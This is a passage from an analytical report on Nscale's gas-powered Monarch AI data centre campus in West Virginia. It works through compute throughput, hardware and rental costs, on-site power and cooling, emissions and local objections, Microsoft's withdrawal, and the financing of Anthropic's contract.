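Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 10²⁷ operations, slightly more than three times as many as the 10-trillion-weight model in NVIDIA's training claim. The time depends on the speed of the machines and on *utilisation*, the share of their peak speed that goes into calculations the model needs. At 40% utilisation in 4-bit arithmetic, the whole campus would need:

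10²⁷ ÷ (15.05 × 10²¹ × 0.4) ≈ 166,000 seconds

That is about 46 hours. Other number formats take longer:

| Number format, at 40% utilisation | Anthropic's building | All three buildings |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit (NVFP4) | 5.6 days | 1.9 days |
| 8-bit | 11 days | 3.8 days |
| 16-bit | 49 days | 17 days |

These times are optimistic, especially the one for 4-bit arithmetic on the whole campus. Developers usually keep the most sensitive parts of a calculation in a more precise format to stop small errors from building up. Even a small share of slow arithmetic has a large effect. If 10% of the operations use 16-bit numbers and the rest use 4-bit numbers, the average speed of a Rubin GPU is:

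1 ÷ (0.9 ÷ 35 + 0.1 ÷ 4) ≈ 19.7 petaflops

The chip reaches only 56% of its 4-bit peak, even though its circuits are never idle. Its memory also doesn't supply data any faster when the arithmetic speeds up, so 4-bit calculations are more likely than 16-bit ones to wait for data.

The network is a bigger obstacle to using the whole campus for one model. In the earlier training example, 112 racks spent about 1.3 seconds of each step on arithmetic and 0.15 seconds exchanging results. If 5,970 racks shared the same 50 million tokens, the arithmetic would take about 0.024 seconds but the exchange would still take at least 0.15, so the GPUs would spend more than four fifths of their time waiting.

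The developer could restore the balance by processing about 2.7 billion tokens in each step. But training adjusts the model's weights once per step, so larger steps mean fewer adjustments for the same amount of text. Past a certain size, adding tokens to a step barely improves the adjustment, and the extra arithmetic is largely wasted. It usually makes more sense to divide such a campus among several training runs, experiments and customers' requests.

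Breakdowns also matter more as the number of machines grows. If each GPU, with its share of cables and switches, failed once in ten years on average, a campus with 430,000 of them would have about 118 failures a day, or one every 12 minutes. If each failure stopped the whole run for three minutes while the software restarted from a saved copy, the campus would lose almost six hours a day. Engineers can avoid much of that loss by keeping spare racks ready and letting unaffected copies of the model continue, but the spare racks sit idle until needed.

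A developer that achieved 15% of the 4-bit peak instead of 40% would need about 15 days for a run of 10²⁷ operations in the first building, or 5 days on the whole campus. The single-building estimate is more realistic because a run there needs a third as many GPUs to work together and Anthropic has a contract for the building. The main benefit of that speed may be that a developer can try an expensive idea, see the result within weeks and try again.

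### What the hardware would cost

Planning documents put the cost of the full campus and its power plant at about $71 billion, of which $47 billion is for chips, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain's Nscale*. Dividing the chip cost by the estimated hardware gives:

$47 billion ÷ 5,970 racks ≈ $7.9 million per rack

$47 billion ÷ 430,000 GPUs ≈ $109,000 per GPU

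Including the buildings and the power plant raises the cost to $11.9 million per rack, or $165,000 per GPU. If Nscale divided the costs in proportion to power, Anthropic's building would account for about $16 billion of the chip cost and $24 billion of the total. The first building would probably cost more than its proportional share, because it needs roads, gas supply and other shared infrastructure before the other two exist.

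The price per rack is only a rough guide. "Chips" might mean complete racks with their networks and storage, or something narrower, and the planners may have assumed a different number of racks. The $47 billion comes to $8.8 million per rack for 5,360 racks, or $7.4 million for 6,370. The planning documents were written more than a year before delivery, and the eventual price will also depend on Nscale's discount from NVIDIA and on the cost of memory, which has been rising.

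The $24 billion for everything except chips is easier to check. According to measuredai, Nscale advertises "more than $20 billion" of investment in the campus and its power plant. Measuredai treats the servers as a separate, larger cost.

The planning documents' figure of $47 billion for chips is lower than a common rule of thumb would suggest. The Information puts the cost of NVIDIA-powered servers at more than $50 billion per gigawatt, and measuredai uses roughly the same number. At that rate, servers for 1.35 gigawatts would cost about $67 billion, over 40% more than the documents give. The rule of thumb fits the campus total of $71 billion much better, as that works out to about $53 billion per gigawatt. The $50 billion may therefore be closer to the price of a complete data centre than to the price of its servers. Otherwise, the planning documents leave out much of the computing equipment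 or assume a low price for it.

The chips also have the shortest commercial life of any part of the campus. measuredai gives a GPU's working life as about four years. Spread over four years, $47 billion comes to nearly $12 billion a year, before interest, fuel or staff. The buildings could serve several generations of hardware, but each refit would be another very large purchase.

### How Monarch compares with other large sites

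A complete 1.35-gigawatt phase would be large even by the standards of the biggest AI companies. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, reported 1.7 gigawatts of existing computing capacity across the company at the end of September 2026, according to EconoTimes. Monarch was still under construction, but its first phase would have about 80% as much power on a single campus.

Power alone would understate Monarch's speed in that comparison. Per kilowatt, a Vera Rubin rack has 1.4 to 1.7 times the 4-bit training speed of a GB300 rack. If all of SpaceX's 1.7 gigawatts ran GB300 racks, Monarch would be 11% to 35% faster at 4-bit training despite using less power. Its advantage would be larger if SpaceX used older chips, and would disappear if SpaceX installed Vera Rubin racks, which it has time to do before Nscale finishes.

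The project is much more extreme when compared with Nscale's own record. Nscale's Texas site for Microsoft was to start at 240 megawatts and its Narvik campus is designed for 230, so Monarch's first phase would be more than five times the size of either. That phase's 1.35 gigawatts would nearly equal the 1.37 gigawatts that Nscale had running or under contract in total at the end of August, which already included Anthropic's building. By mid-November Nscale had about 50,000 GPUs in operation across seven sites, less than an eighth of the number it would have to install at Monarch.

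## How would the site power and cool the racks?

Monarch would burn natural gas in 864 engines, each driving a 2.5-megawatt generator, and would open without a connection to the public grid. Monarch Cloud Campus LLC, Nscale's company for the site, described this plan in an air permit application filed on 20 April 2026 with the West Virginia Department of Environmental Protection (WVDEP). Ross (2026) reported the application's main contents in *Point Pleasant data center*, and measuredai described the engineering in more detail. The state could still change the figures Nscale applied for.

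### Three buildings and twelve power nodes

Each of the three H-shaped buildings holds racks in its four wings and the main network, electrical and cooling equipment in its central core. Nscale can bring a building into use one wing at a time. One of the buildings would stand on the runway of the former Mason County Airport, according to Ross.

Each wing has its own power node of 72 engines, arranged in eight halls of nine. At 3,513 horsepower, each engine is small for a power station. If one fails, the wing loses less than 2% of its peak power demand, whereas the failure of a single large turbine could cut power to half a building.

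For emergencies, measuredai lists 48 large diesel engines, 12 smaller ones and six for fire pumps. Six gas-burning heaters bring its total to 72. Ross counts 120 extra engines, exactly 48 more, so one of the two counts probably has the number of large diesels wrong. If 48 is right and each supplies about 4 megawatts, a typical size for the model, they could carry roughly a tenth of the site's peak demand. That would keep the pumps, controls and central network running, but not the GPUs. NVIDIA's DSX design treats backup power the same way.

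### From 1.35 to 2.16 gigawatts

The three power figures for Monarch fit together if 1.35 gigawatts is the IT load:

| | One wing | One building | Campus |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT load | 112.5 MW | 450 MW | 1,350 MW |
| Site peak demand | 150 MW | 600 MW | 1,800 MW |
| Installed generation | 180 MW | 720 MW | 2,160 MW |
| Gas engines | 72 | 288 | 864 |
| Engines to spare at the peak | 12 | 48 | 144 |

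The gap between the first two rows, 37.5 megawatts per wing, looked too large for liquid-cooled racks, but the cooling plan could explain it. measuredai describes chilled-water plants, which use refrigeration. On a hot day a chiller moves perhaps four units of heat for each unit of electricity, so removing 112.5 megawatts of heat would take about 28 megawatts of electricity. Fans, pumps and electrical losses could account for the other 9 or so. The application therefore seems to allow for the worst case, in which chillers cool everything on the hottest afternoon of the year.

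The gap between the second and third rows is spare capacity. It comes to 360 megawatts, or 20% more than peak demand.

Whether twelve spare engines per wing are enough depends on whether the nodes can share power. If each engine is out of service 8% of the time, a wing relying only on its own 72 engines would have more than twelve out at once for about 38 hours a year. If the four nodes of a building shared their 288 engines, shortages would total less than a minute a year. According to measuredai, the drawings show connections between neighbouring nodes. This calculation assumes that engines break down independently, so it leaves out faults that stop many at once.

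Nscale's agreement with Caterpillar is for 2 gigawatts, which would be 800 engines instead of 864. The difference may just be rounding, but if it isn't, the spare capacity at peak demand falls from 360 megawatts to 200.

### The gas supply

The fuel supply is the most obvious source of such a fault. All the gas would arrive through the Prosperity Line, a 30-mile pipeline from Putnam County that the utility Hope Gas is to build for $250 million. measuredai estimates that the plant would burn 0.3 to 0.4 billion cubic feet a day. The source of the gas isn't public, but measuredai makes a good case that it would be the Mountaineer XPress, a large interstate pipeline that crosses both counties. Monarch would take 11% to 15% of that line's capacity, but existing customers have already booked about 98% of the total.

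Gas would reach the campus at around 1,300 pounds per square inch, and three stations would reduce it to less than 150 for the engines. Six heaters would warm the gas first, because it cools sharply as it expands. If the supply stopped upstream, the gas already in the pipe might last a few hours, which is long enough to save the customers' work and shut down in an orderly way. The batteries and diesels could not replace the engines for long.

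### Why the campus makes its own power

Nscale chose this arrangement for speed. A large new customer has to wait while the grid operator studies the connection's effects and builds any lines it requires. measuredai puts the wait at four to seven years. By that estimate, a developer that applied in March 2026 would have been connected between 2030 and 2033, but the first Monarch racks were due in late 2027.

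Many other developers also want to power their data centres with dedicated gas plants. The Environmental Integrity Project counted 74 gas power plants proposed for American data centres, and Fortune (2026) reported that the ones BloombergNEF tracks are spread over 22 states. But Project Tamarack, a $12 billion campus announced in September and also in Mason County, would take its power from the grid, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *$12B Data Center Coming to Mason County, WV* (2026). Its stated need is 2.16 gigawatts, equal to Monarch's installed generation.

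House Bill 2014, the 2025 state law on microgrids, makes Monarch's approach much easier. The state's Public Service Commission would normally regulate a company that generates and sells this much electricity. The law exempts a certified microgrid from the commission's control over rates and conditions of service, and from having to prove that the public needs the plant. It also dropped an earlier requirement that microgrids use renewable energy.

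A microgrid may later sell up to 10% of the electricity it generates, but only on the wholesale market. If that limit applied at every moment, Monarch could export at most 200 megawatts when its own demand peaked at 1.8 gigawatts. Exporting that much would use a little over half of its spare generation and leave fewer engines in reserve for the racks.

Under the law, utility customers outside the microgrid also "shall not bear any construction or operational costs" of equipment that serves only the microgrid. This doesn't protect them from a rise in gas prices if new plants push up demand. Counties and towns may not restrict a certified project, and local zoning and building-code enforcement don't apply to it. In return, data centres pay property tax at the ordinary rate. The state puts half of any increase in revenue under the law towards cutting income tax, and 30% goes to the county where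 the project stands.

### Running synchronised GPUs without a grid

The uneven power draw of a training job strains a small power system. In the earlier training example, 112 racks calculated for 1.3 seconds and then exchanged results for 0.15 seconds. If their power fell by 40% during each exchange, the load would drop by 10 megawatts and recover about every 1.5 seconds. measuredai describes swings of a similar size, 10 to 20 megawatts, several times a second. The power draw of a job that filled Anthropic's building could in principle swing by 185 megawatts if nothing smoothed it.

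These swings change the engines' speed. American electricity alternates 60 times a second, and the generators on a network turn in step with it. When demand drops suddenly, the engines have too much power for the load and speed up, and when demand jumps, they slow down. A swing of 10 megawatts makes no visible difference on the public grid because so many heavy generators turn together, but it is 7% of peak demand for one wing at Monarch.

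If a node's spinning parts store 180 megajoules, as much energy as it produces in one second at full output, a building-wide job that paused for 0.15 seconds would cut each wing's load by about 46 megawatts and raise the frequency by more than 1 hertz before the load returned. Large grids normally stay within a few hundredths of a hertz of their nominal frequency. Repeated pauses are also a problem, because pulses that match the natural rhythm of the engines and their controls can build up like pushes on a swing.

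A crash would be worse than a pause. If the same job failed and its racks fell to 30% of full power, each wing would suddenly have 81 megawatts more power than it needed. Without batteries or a very quick response from the controls, the engines would pass 66 hertz in less than half a second. Protection systems typically shut engines down at that frequency, so one software fault could black out the building.

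Caterpillar advertises that its engines can go from zero to full load in about seven seconds. That is fast for a power plant and far too slow for any of these events, so something else has to act first:

| What responds | How quickly | What it can handle |
|---|---|---|
| Capacitors in the racks | Thousandths of a second | Pauses within a training step |
| Site batteries | Hundredths of a second | Longer swings, crashes and engine failures |
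| Engines already running | About seven seconds | Lasting changes in load |
| Engines on standby | Probably minutes | Breakdowns and maintenance |

To cover the 0.15-second pause, the capacitors would need to supply only about 190 joules per GPU, roughly what a kettle uses in a tenth of a second. But they empty almost at once, and NVIDIA says they lower the peak during training by 13%, which suggests that other equipment has to handle part of the power swings.

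Batteries connected alongside the generators smooth the remaining swings in demand on the engines by discharging when the load rises and charging when it falls. After the crash in the example, a battery would have to absorb 81 megawatts at first, then less and less over the seven seconds while the engines throttled back. The total is only 79 kilowatt-hours, about what a large electric car's battery holds. Smoothing alone therefore requires high power but little storage. Running a wing at its peak for ten minutes during an outage would take much more storage, 25 megawatt-hours.

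measuredai expects Monarch's batteries to do both jobs but gives no size for them. NVIDIA's testing procedure for large batteries, published in 2026, would be one way to find out whether they can follow a real training load. Nscale would have to do such tests before handing a wing to a customer, since a power system that works well with ordinary servers could still fail on its first big training run.

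Software can help the batteries, but only if it works inside the servers. The controller at Meta that Ardestani and colleagues describe averages its readings over seven seconds, so it would miss the swings. A developer can instead have the GPUs do pointless arithmetic during each pause to keep their power draw steady, which would raise electricity use by about 4% in the example. Running many unrelated jobs also helps, because their pauses fall at different times and partly cancel out. A building used mostly to answer users' requests would strain the engines much less than one that trains a single model.

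### From the chip to the outside air

Monarch would cool its racks with closed loops like those in the DSX design. Liquid would carry heat from the chips to the building's water, and dry coolers would then release it to the air. Dry radiators would cool the gas engines in the same way, according to measuredai.

At full load, each wing would need about 2,700 litres of water per second if the water warmed by 10°C on its way through. If the air also warmed by 10°C, the coolers would have to blow nearly 10,000 cubic metres of it per second. This is why the cooling equipment takes up so much space around such a building.

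A dry cooler can't make water colder than the air around it. On a 35°C afternoon, it might cool the water to 41°C, and the heat exchanger would add about 4°C before the liquid reached the racks. The liquid would arrive at about 45°C, the maximum NVIDIA allows, so the site could cool the racks without chillers. If Nscale wanted to supply liquid at 25°C, it would have to run chillers for much of the year, because dry coolers alone would need outdoor air below about 15°C, which is rare on a summer day in West Virginia.

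Warm-water cooling could free a lot of power. If cooling and losses added only a tenth to the IT load, as in NVIDIA's illustration, the campus would peak at just under 1.5 gigawatts instead of 1.8. The 315 megawatts saved could run more than 1,100 additional Vera Rubin racks with their supporting equipment, or Nscale could burn less gas. The campus would still need some chillers, so the actual saving would be smaller.

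The engines would give off more heat than the computers. By measuredai's estimate of gas use, the fuel would supply roughly 4.4 gigawatts, of which about 1.8 would become electricity and the other 2.6 would leave as heat through exhaust stacks and radiators. The racks would also turn their electricity into heat, so the campus would release nearly all 4.4 gigawatts into the surrounding air and soil.

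### Whether cooling would use drinking water

Nscale promises that Monarch will not take cooling water from Mason County's drinking supply. This is believable because the design uses closed loops, which need one filling and occasional top-ups. If the loops hold 20 litres for each kilowatt of computing, filling them for the whole 1.35-gigawatt campus would take 27 million litres. Evaporative towers would use almost 50 million litres a day to cool the same computers.

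The promise not to use water covers only cooling and only the public supply. The site's earlier developer, Fidelis, advertised access to industrial water, according to measuredai, so the campus may well use water from another source. Staff, fire protection and dust control will also need some. The county has looked at doubling the capacity of its Lakin treatment plant, which suggests it expects demand to grow around the project even if the cooling loops add none.

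Pollution is a more serious risk to drinking water than the campus's water consumption. The campus lies within the protection areas for two public water sources and would hold large amounts of diesel and treated cooling liquid, which could spill even with a closed cooling loop. Dry cooling saves water, but on hot days its fans and chillers use more electricity than evaporative towers would, so the campus would burn more gas.

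### Emissions and the promise of carbon storage

The application gives the plant's maximum greenhouse gas emissions as 11 million tons of CO2-equivalent a year. This unit expresses methane and other gases as the amount of CO2 with the same warming effect. If these are short tons, as is usual in American air permits, the total is 10 million metric tonnes. The figure is based on the engines running for 8,725 hours a year, which is all but 35 of the hours in a year.

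Actual emissions should be lower, since 144 of the 864 engines are spares. Running at the 1.8-gigawatt peak all year would produce about 9.2 million tons, and running at an average of 80% of that load would produce 7.3 million. The gap between estimated and actual emissions may still be smaller than at an ordinary power station. According to PC Gamer, the energy researcher Jon Koomey told Wired that gas plants for data centres may behave differently from ordinary ones. An ordinary plant reduces its output at night, when the public uses less electricity, but the owner of GPUs that cost $109,000 each wants them busy at all hours.

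The Sierra Club's November 2026 report *Artificial Intelligence, Real Pollution* places Monarch among the twelve highest-emitting American data centre projects with their own gas plants. According to the report, the application covers only the first phase. At the same rate, an eight-gigawatt plant could emit about 41 million tons a year.

Other pollutants matter more to the neighbours:

| Pollutant | Maximum, tons a year |
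|---|---|
| Carbon monoxide | 1,044 |
| Hazardous air pollutants, all kinds | about 620 |
| of which formaldehyde | about 299 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 506 |
| Sulphur dioxide | 48 |
| Fine particles | 39 |

The formaldehyde figure comes from WVDEP's preliminary review, as reported by Meadows (2026) in *West Virginia Deserves the Full Story on Data Centers*. Formaldehyde can cause cancer, and the federal threshold for a major source is 10 tons a year of any one hazardous pollutant. The review found that the plant could meet the air-quality rules.

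These totals depend heavily on how well the exhaust catalysts work. They are supposed to remove 95% of the formaldehyde and 98% of the nitrogen oxides. If they removed only 90% of the formaldehyde, formaldehyde emissions would double to about 600 tons. Nitrogen oxide emissions would also double if removal fell to 96%. Catalysts wear out, and Monarch would have 864 sets of them, so residents would learn more from regular exhaust tests than from the numbers in the application.

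Nscale said in March that it was "pursuing carbon sequestration to offset emissions". Sequestration means storing CO2 underground. measuredai found no amount, date or operator for the plan. Capturing the CO2 at Monarch would be difficult because it would leave through hundreds of small stacks, very diluted. Nscale would need to collect and treat the exhaust from all twelve nodes, and the capture equipment would also use power.

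The word "offset" could include storing CO2 from somewhere else. Before the data centre, Fidelis spent about three years planning a hydrogen plant on the site. Mountain Media reports that a company with links to Fidelis has state approval for a biomass-burning facility a short distance up the road. Storing the CO2 from burned biomass can remove some CO2 from the air, provided the plants grow back. Balancing even 7 million tons a year would take a very large operation, and the emissions are best counted in full until Nscale names a project.

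Nscale would own the gas engines, so their emissions would count toward the tenant's supply-chain total rather than its direct emissions. In March, when Microsoft was still the expected tenant, the campaign group Stand.earth estimated that Monarch could raise Microsoft's emissions by 44%, according to *One Microsoft data center in West Virginia could raise the company’s emissions* (2026).

### What residents object to

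The first complaints were about construction. In the spring, people in the subdivision next to the site reported dust and flooding, and a state inspector recorded "large dust clouds" on 5 May. On 11 July, heavy rain overwhelmed the barriers along the southern edge of the site and carried muddy water onto neighbouring properties. WVDEP (2026) ordered the company to repair the barriers. It also stopped earthmoving in another part of the site, where work had begun before the required sediment controls were in place. The company told the department it was cleaning up and repairing the affected homes at its own expense.

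The second finding is more worrying because the company chose to start work without the controls, whereas a severe storm can defeat even reasonable precautions. Running the power plant will require the same kind of discipline for decades.

Noise is a longer-term concern. At the same distance from a house, 864 identical engines would be about 29 decibels louder than one, which most people would hear as roughly eight times as loud. Ross reports that Nscale has promised earth banks and trees around the site and noise-reducing systems inside the buildings. Banks and enclosures can work well, but trees do little unless the belt is very deep. A noise limit measured at the nearest homes would be easier to enforce than any of these promises.

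Morgan King of the West Virginia Citizen Action Group told Ross that the plant would have a significant effect on public health. Opponents mention asthma and other lung diseases. Nick Preservati, who directs the state's Office of Energy, replied that the plant's maximum emissions were similar to those of existing power plants and in some cases lower. According to Meadows, he also argued that jobs and a stronger economy improve health. Both statements may be true without addressing the concerns of neighbours, who would breathe the exhaust even if they didn't get one of the jobs.

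The state has to decide on the permit before the plant exists, so the plant's maximum potential emissions are the only sensible basis for the decision. Actual emissions will probably be lower, and Meadows, who supports the project, objects to ranking a plant by its potential emissions before it has run.

The new tax revenue would be considerable for a county of about 27,000 people. Nscale advertises more than $80 million a year, half of it for Mason County's schools. According to Meadows, the state treasurer's office estimates that Monarch and Tamarack together could bring the schools about $90 million a year.

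Residents have few ways to bargain over these terms, because House Bill 2014 took the zoning decision away from local government. Schulz (2026) reported on local communities' frustration in August, in *As Data Centers Eye W.Va., Local Communities Feel Overlooked*. Johnson (2026), in *Data center construction continues despite local pushback*, reported that by October local governments and community groups in the state were demanding more oversight of data centres while the state continued to develop them. People near Monarch can make their case mainly through the state's air and water permits, which cover pollution but not whether a gas plant of this size should be beside a subdivision.

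## Why did Microsoft leave, and who will use the systems?

Microsoft left Monarch in the summer of 2026 without giving a public reason. Anthropic now has a contract for the first of the three buildings, and about 890 of the planned 1,350 megawatts have no known customer. Nscale still has to raise at least $30 billion to build what Anthropic has agreed to rent, and Anthropic can cancel if Nscale doesn't raise the money.

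### Microsoft's departure

In late August, Bloomberg cited unnamed sources in reporting that Microsoft had withdrawn earlier in the summer. Press articles were still calling Microsoft the anchor tenant on 22 August, and some continued to do so afterwards. The Energy Mag's *Nvidia-Backed Nscale Touts $103 Billion Contract Book Ahead of IPO* mentions a loan that Nscale closed on 31 August, yet it still lists the 1.35-gigawatt letter as if it were in force.

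The only explanation comes from one person, who told Capelouto that Microsoft left during a review of its data centre portfolio and its share of on-site power generation. Microsoft declined to comment. The review of on-site generation presumably concerned how much of Microsoft's computing should depend on power plants beside the data centres. Monarch would have raised that share sharply, because gas engines were to supply the whole campus. It would also have added a lot to the emissions Microsoft reports.

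On-site power is unlikely to be the full explanation, because Microsoft also turned down capacity at two other Nscale sites that autumn. In October it withdrew from a delayed data centre in Loughton, England, where it would have been the anchor tenant, according to DCD's *Microsoft pulls out of delayed Nscale data center in Loughton, Essex*. In early November, *Nscale's US$35 billion IPO faces fresh uncertainty* (Lee, 2026) reported that Microsoft had decided not to use an option to expand in Texas. The option covered 700 megawatts from late 2027, on top of the 240 megawatts Microsoft already had there, according to the research firm Sacra.

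The Texas decision is more informative than the withdrawal from Loughton, which the delay there could explain by itself. The Texas option and the Monarch letter covered up to 2.05 gigawatts of capacity starting in late 2027, about one and a half times everything Nscale had running or under contract at the end of August. Microsoft seems to have wanted less new capacity from Nscale in late 2027, whatever the power source. It may have needed less in total, found better terms elsewhere or doubted that Nscale could deliver so much at once.

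Microsoft kept some ties to Nscale. According to Bloomberg, cited by 李 in *AI数据中心“新贵”Nscale IPO*, Microsoft's contracts with Nscale were worth about $43.8 billion in September and ran until 2033.

Google also held talks about Monarch. Capelouto's source says they failed because of an internal review of Google's computing needs and capital spending. Google did not respond to Semafor's request for comment, but the explanation fits what its parent company, Alphabet, told investors in July, which was that its infrastructure investment had more than doubled and that it had spent more cash in the quarter than it brought in. Google also does its most advanced AI work on its own chips, so a building full of NVIDIA racks would be less useful to it than to most customers.

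Two of the world's most experienced data centre operators therefore considered Monarch and decided against it. That is some evidence against the project, but both had large data centre networks they could use instead. Anthropic had been short of computing power all year. Data Centre Review reports that the company had to tighten usage limits on some Claude services, and raised them only after agreeing to rent more than 300 megawatts of capacity from SpaceX.

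### What Anthropic agreed to

On 26 August, Bloomberg cited unnamed sources in reporting that Anthropic would pay $45 billion over six years, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Escalates Cloud Spending With $45 Billion Nscale Agreement*. The contract covers about 460 megawatts of Vera Rubin systems, which would start operating in late 2027. Aker, the Norwegian shareholder, confirmed a contract of roughly that value in a regulatory notice but did not name the customer.

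Official documents have since settled who the customer is. Nscale's prospectus of 18 September names Anthropic and values the agreements at up to $44.6 billion, as Rijo reports. Anthropic's own prospectus describes extensive commitments to Nscale, according to Resvoll (2026), in *Anthropic letter på sløret om Nscale-avtale*. The evidence for other parts of the story is weaker:

| Point | Where it comes from |
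|---|---|
| A contract worth about $45 billion exists | Aker's regulatory notice |
| Anthropic is the customer | Both companies' prospectuses |
| The value is "up to" $44.6 billion | Nscale's prospectus |
| Anthropic can end the contract in some circumstances | Nscale's prospectus, as the press describes it |
| 460 megawatts, in the first of three buildings | Unnamed sources |
| Vera Rubin systems from late 2027 | Unnamed sources, consistent with the March plan |
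| Why Microsoft and Google left | One unnamed source |

The words "up to" leave room for Anthropic to pay less, perhaps because the price depends on how much capacity Nscale delivers and when.

Anthropic can use the building to train new Claude models, answer customers' requests, or both. It has had trouble with usage limits, so at least part of any new capacity would probably go to serving customers. That would also strain Monarch's gas engines less than one enormous training job.

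Monarch is also only one of Anthropic's suppliers. Capelouto lists agreements worth $50 billion with the neocloud Fluidstack and $45 billion with SpaceX, all signed within a few months. A delay in West Virginia would hurt Anthropic, but it would hurt Nscale far more.

### The price per megawatt and per GPU

If Anthropic pays the full amount for six years of service, the price is:

$44.6 billion ÷ (460 megawatts × 6 years) ≈ $16.2 million per megawatt per year

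The price per GPU depends on how many GPUs the building holds. The estimates based on its power ranged from 131,000 to 156,000 GPUs. Six years is about 52,600 hours.

| GPUs in the building | Price per GPU-hour |
|---|---|
| 131,000 | $6.47 |
| 147,000 | $5.77 |
| 156,000 | $5.44 |

These prices hold only if every GPU is available for the full six years. If Nscale installed the racks evenly over the first year and the contract still ended on the same date, the middle figure would rise to about $6.30. Anthropic also pays for hours when a GPU is idle or broken, unless the contract discounts those hours. A GPU that did useful work 80% of the time would cost about $7.20 per useful hour.

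The rate covers the chips, building, network, power and staff. The March figures allowed 3.14 kilowatts per GPU. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity would cost 31 cents an hour, or about 5% of the rate. This helps explain why AI companies accept expensive or unpopular sources of power. Cutting the electricity cost by a fifth would lower the rate by only 1%, whereas waiting for a grid connection would mean going without the computers for several years.

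In the earlier example of a two-trillion-weight model, one rack generated at most about 32,600 tokens per second for 440 users with very long conversations. At $5.77 per GPU-hour, a rack costs $415 an hour, so a million tokens would cost at least about $3.50. Tokens would cost much less in shorter conversations, because the rack could serve more people at once.

Microsoft's Texas contract offers a rough comparison. Sacra values it at up to $14 billion for 104,000 GB300 GPUs, or about $135,000 per GPU over the whole contract. Anthropic would pay about $303,000 per GPU, which is 2.25 times as much. A Rubin GPU has 2.3 times the 4-bit training speed of a GB300 and 2.5 times the memory bandwidth, so Anthropic would get slightly more computing for its money. Its advantage would be larger if the Texas contract is shorter than its own. If the Texas contract lasts five years, for example, Anthropic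 would pay only 1.9 times as much per GPU per year.

Anthropic's six-year rental is longer than the four years that measuredai estimates the chips will last. NVIDIA will probably have released several faster systems by late 2033, so in the last two years of the contract, Anthropic could be paying 2027 prices for hardware that its competitors have replaced. After the contract ends, Nscale bears the risk, because it will own old racks and need a new customer for the building.

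### The second building

By October, Anthropic and Nscale were discussing another contract of about the same size, according to DCD's *Anthropic and Nscale in talks for second $45bn deal*. It would cover the second building at Monarch.

Nscale's order book shows that the two companies had not signed a second contract by mid-November. It totalled $103.4 billion on 31 August and $105.8 billion on 12 November, the date of the amended prospectus, according to Dina (2026), in *Nscale’s IPO filing shows $5.5bn of debt*. The $2.4 billion increase is too small to include a second $45 billion contract. Reports from 3 and 4 December also mention only the first contract, so the second should be treated as unsigned.

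| Part of the first phase | Power | Customer |
|---|---|---|
| First building | about 460 MW | Anthropic, under contract |
| Second building | about 460 MW | None; Anthropic in talks |
| Third building | about 430 MW | None known |

The third building is smaller in this table only to make the total 1,350 megawatts. Two thirds of the first phase has no customer, and that would fall to one third if Anthropic took the second building. Talks are an earlier stage than the letter of intent that Microsoft signed and then abandoned.

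Nscale doesn't have to build all three buildings at once, which limits its losses if some sit empty. But the first building has to cover the shared costs until the others open. Signing Anthropic again would also leave the campus dependent on one company, as it was in March.

### How Anthropic could end the contract

Anthropic's contract is much firmer than Microsoft's letter, but it has conditions. 东方财富网's *Nscale被曝推迟IPO至明年 446亿美元Anthropic合同交付面临融资考验* (2026), a Chinese report on the prospectus, says Anthropic may terminate if Nscale fails to obtain financing or to bring the project into operation on time. 李 adds that the agreement sets specific milestones and strict standards for continuous supply, and that missing them can also end the contract.

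Press accounts of the prospectus do not give the milestone dates or the required level of supply. A standard of 99.5%, for example, would allow about 44 hours of downtime a year. At a site with no grid connection and a single gas pipeline, one serious fault could use up most of that, so the supply standard gives Nscale a strong reason to pay for spare engines and large batteries.

The financing condition is circular. Banks would lend for this building mainly because Anthropic has promised to pay for it, but that promise depends on Nscale getting the financing. Companies usually solve this by agreeing the loan and the final customer terms together. Lenders would probably ask Anthropic to give up some of its exit rights, or at least to allow a grace period if construction ran late. Anthropic has little reason to agree to that without getting something in return.

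Customers have left Nscale before. 李 notes that OpenAI withdrew from Nscale projects in Norway and Britain in April 2026. Microsoft took over the Norwegian capacity, and Google planned to take OpenAI's place in Britain. Nscale has so far replaced customers quickly, and at Monarch it did so within a summer, but this has been during a severe shortage of computing power. A replacement would be harder to find if the shortage eased before the building opened.

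### Where $30 billion might come from

In September, Nscale had no committed financing for the Anthropic agreements. Citing the November amendment, Dina reports that this project alone needs at least $30 billion more. A third of the campus cost in the planning documents would be about $24 billion, so the higher figure may reflect shared infrastructure that has to be built first, more expensive chips, or both.

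Anthropic would pay an average of $7.4 billion a year. At that rate Nscale would need four years of payments to recover $30 billion, before interest and running costs. The interest rate then decides whether the contract makes money. Suppose Nscale borrowed the whole sum and repaid it in equal yearly amounts over the six years:

| Interest rate | Yearly repayment | Left from Anthropic's payment |
|---|---|---|
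| 8% | $6.5 billion | $0.9 billion |
| 10% | $6.9 billion | $0.5 billion |
| 12% | $7.3 billion | $0.1 billion |

The remainder has to cover gas, maintenance, staff and tax. Based on measuredai's estimate of the plant's consumption, gas for one building might cost $110 million to $150 million a year at $3 per thousand cubic feet. At 12% interest, the remainder might not cover even the gas.

Real financing would differ from this calculation because lenders rarely provide the full cost of a project, and they might allow longer than six years for the buildings and power plant, which will outlast the chips. Longer repayment would lower Nscale's payments in the first six years but leave it with debt after Anthropic's contract ended. If Nscale had already borrowed the $30 billion at 8%, each month of delay would cost $200 million in interest and postpone about $620 million of income.

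Nscale's current business is too small to support a loan of this size. According to Dina, the company expects revenue of $307.5 million and a net loss of $1.69 billion for the first nine months of 2026. Its debt rose from $137.4 million at the end of June to $5.5 billion at the end of September. Nscale warned in the November filing that it would have to raise more money to keep growing.

Some signs suggest that Nscale can raise money and put it to use. On 31 August it closed about $3 billion of secured loan commitments for GPUs in Texas and North Carolina, according to The Energy Mag. The nine-month figures imply third-quarter revenue of about $167 million, more than in the first half of the year. The value of its active contracts rose from $2.6 billion at the end of August to $6.4 billion in mid-November.

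Even so, active contracts were only 6% of the order book. The Next Web points out that contracted revenue counts in full at signing, years before a customer pays most of it. The Information's *How Nscale’s Unbuilt Data Centers Undercut Its $35 Billion IPO Pitch* makes the same objection in its headline, and calls Nscale "puny" beside its competitors. The order book is good evidence that customers want the capacity, but much weaker evidence of what Nscale will earn, because more than two fifths of it depends on one unfinanced building.

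### NVIDIA as supplier, shareholder and guarantor

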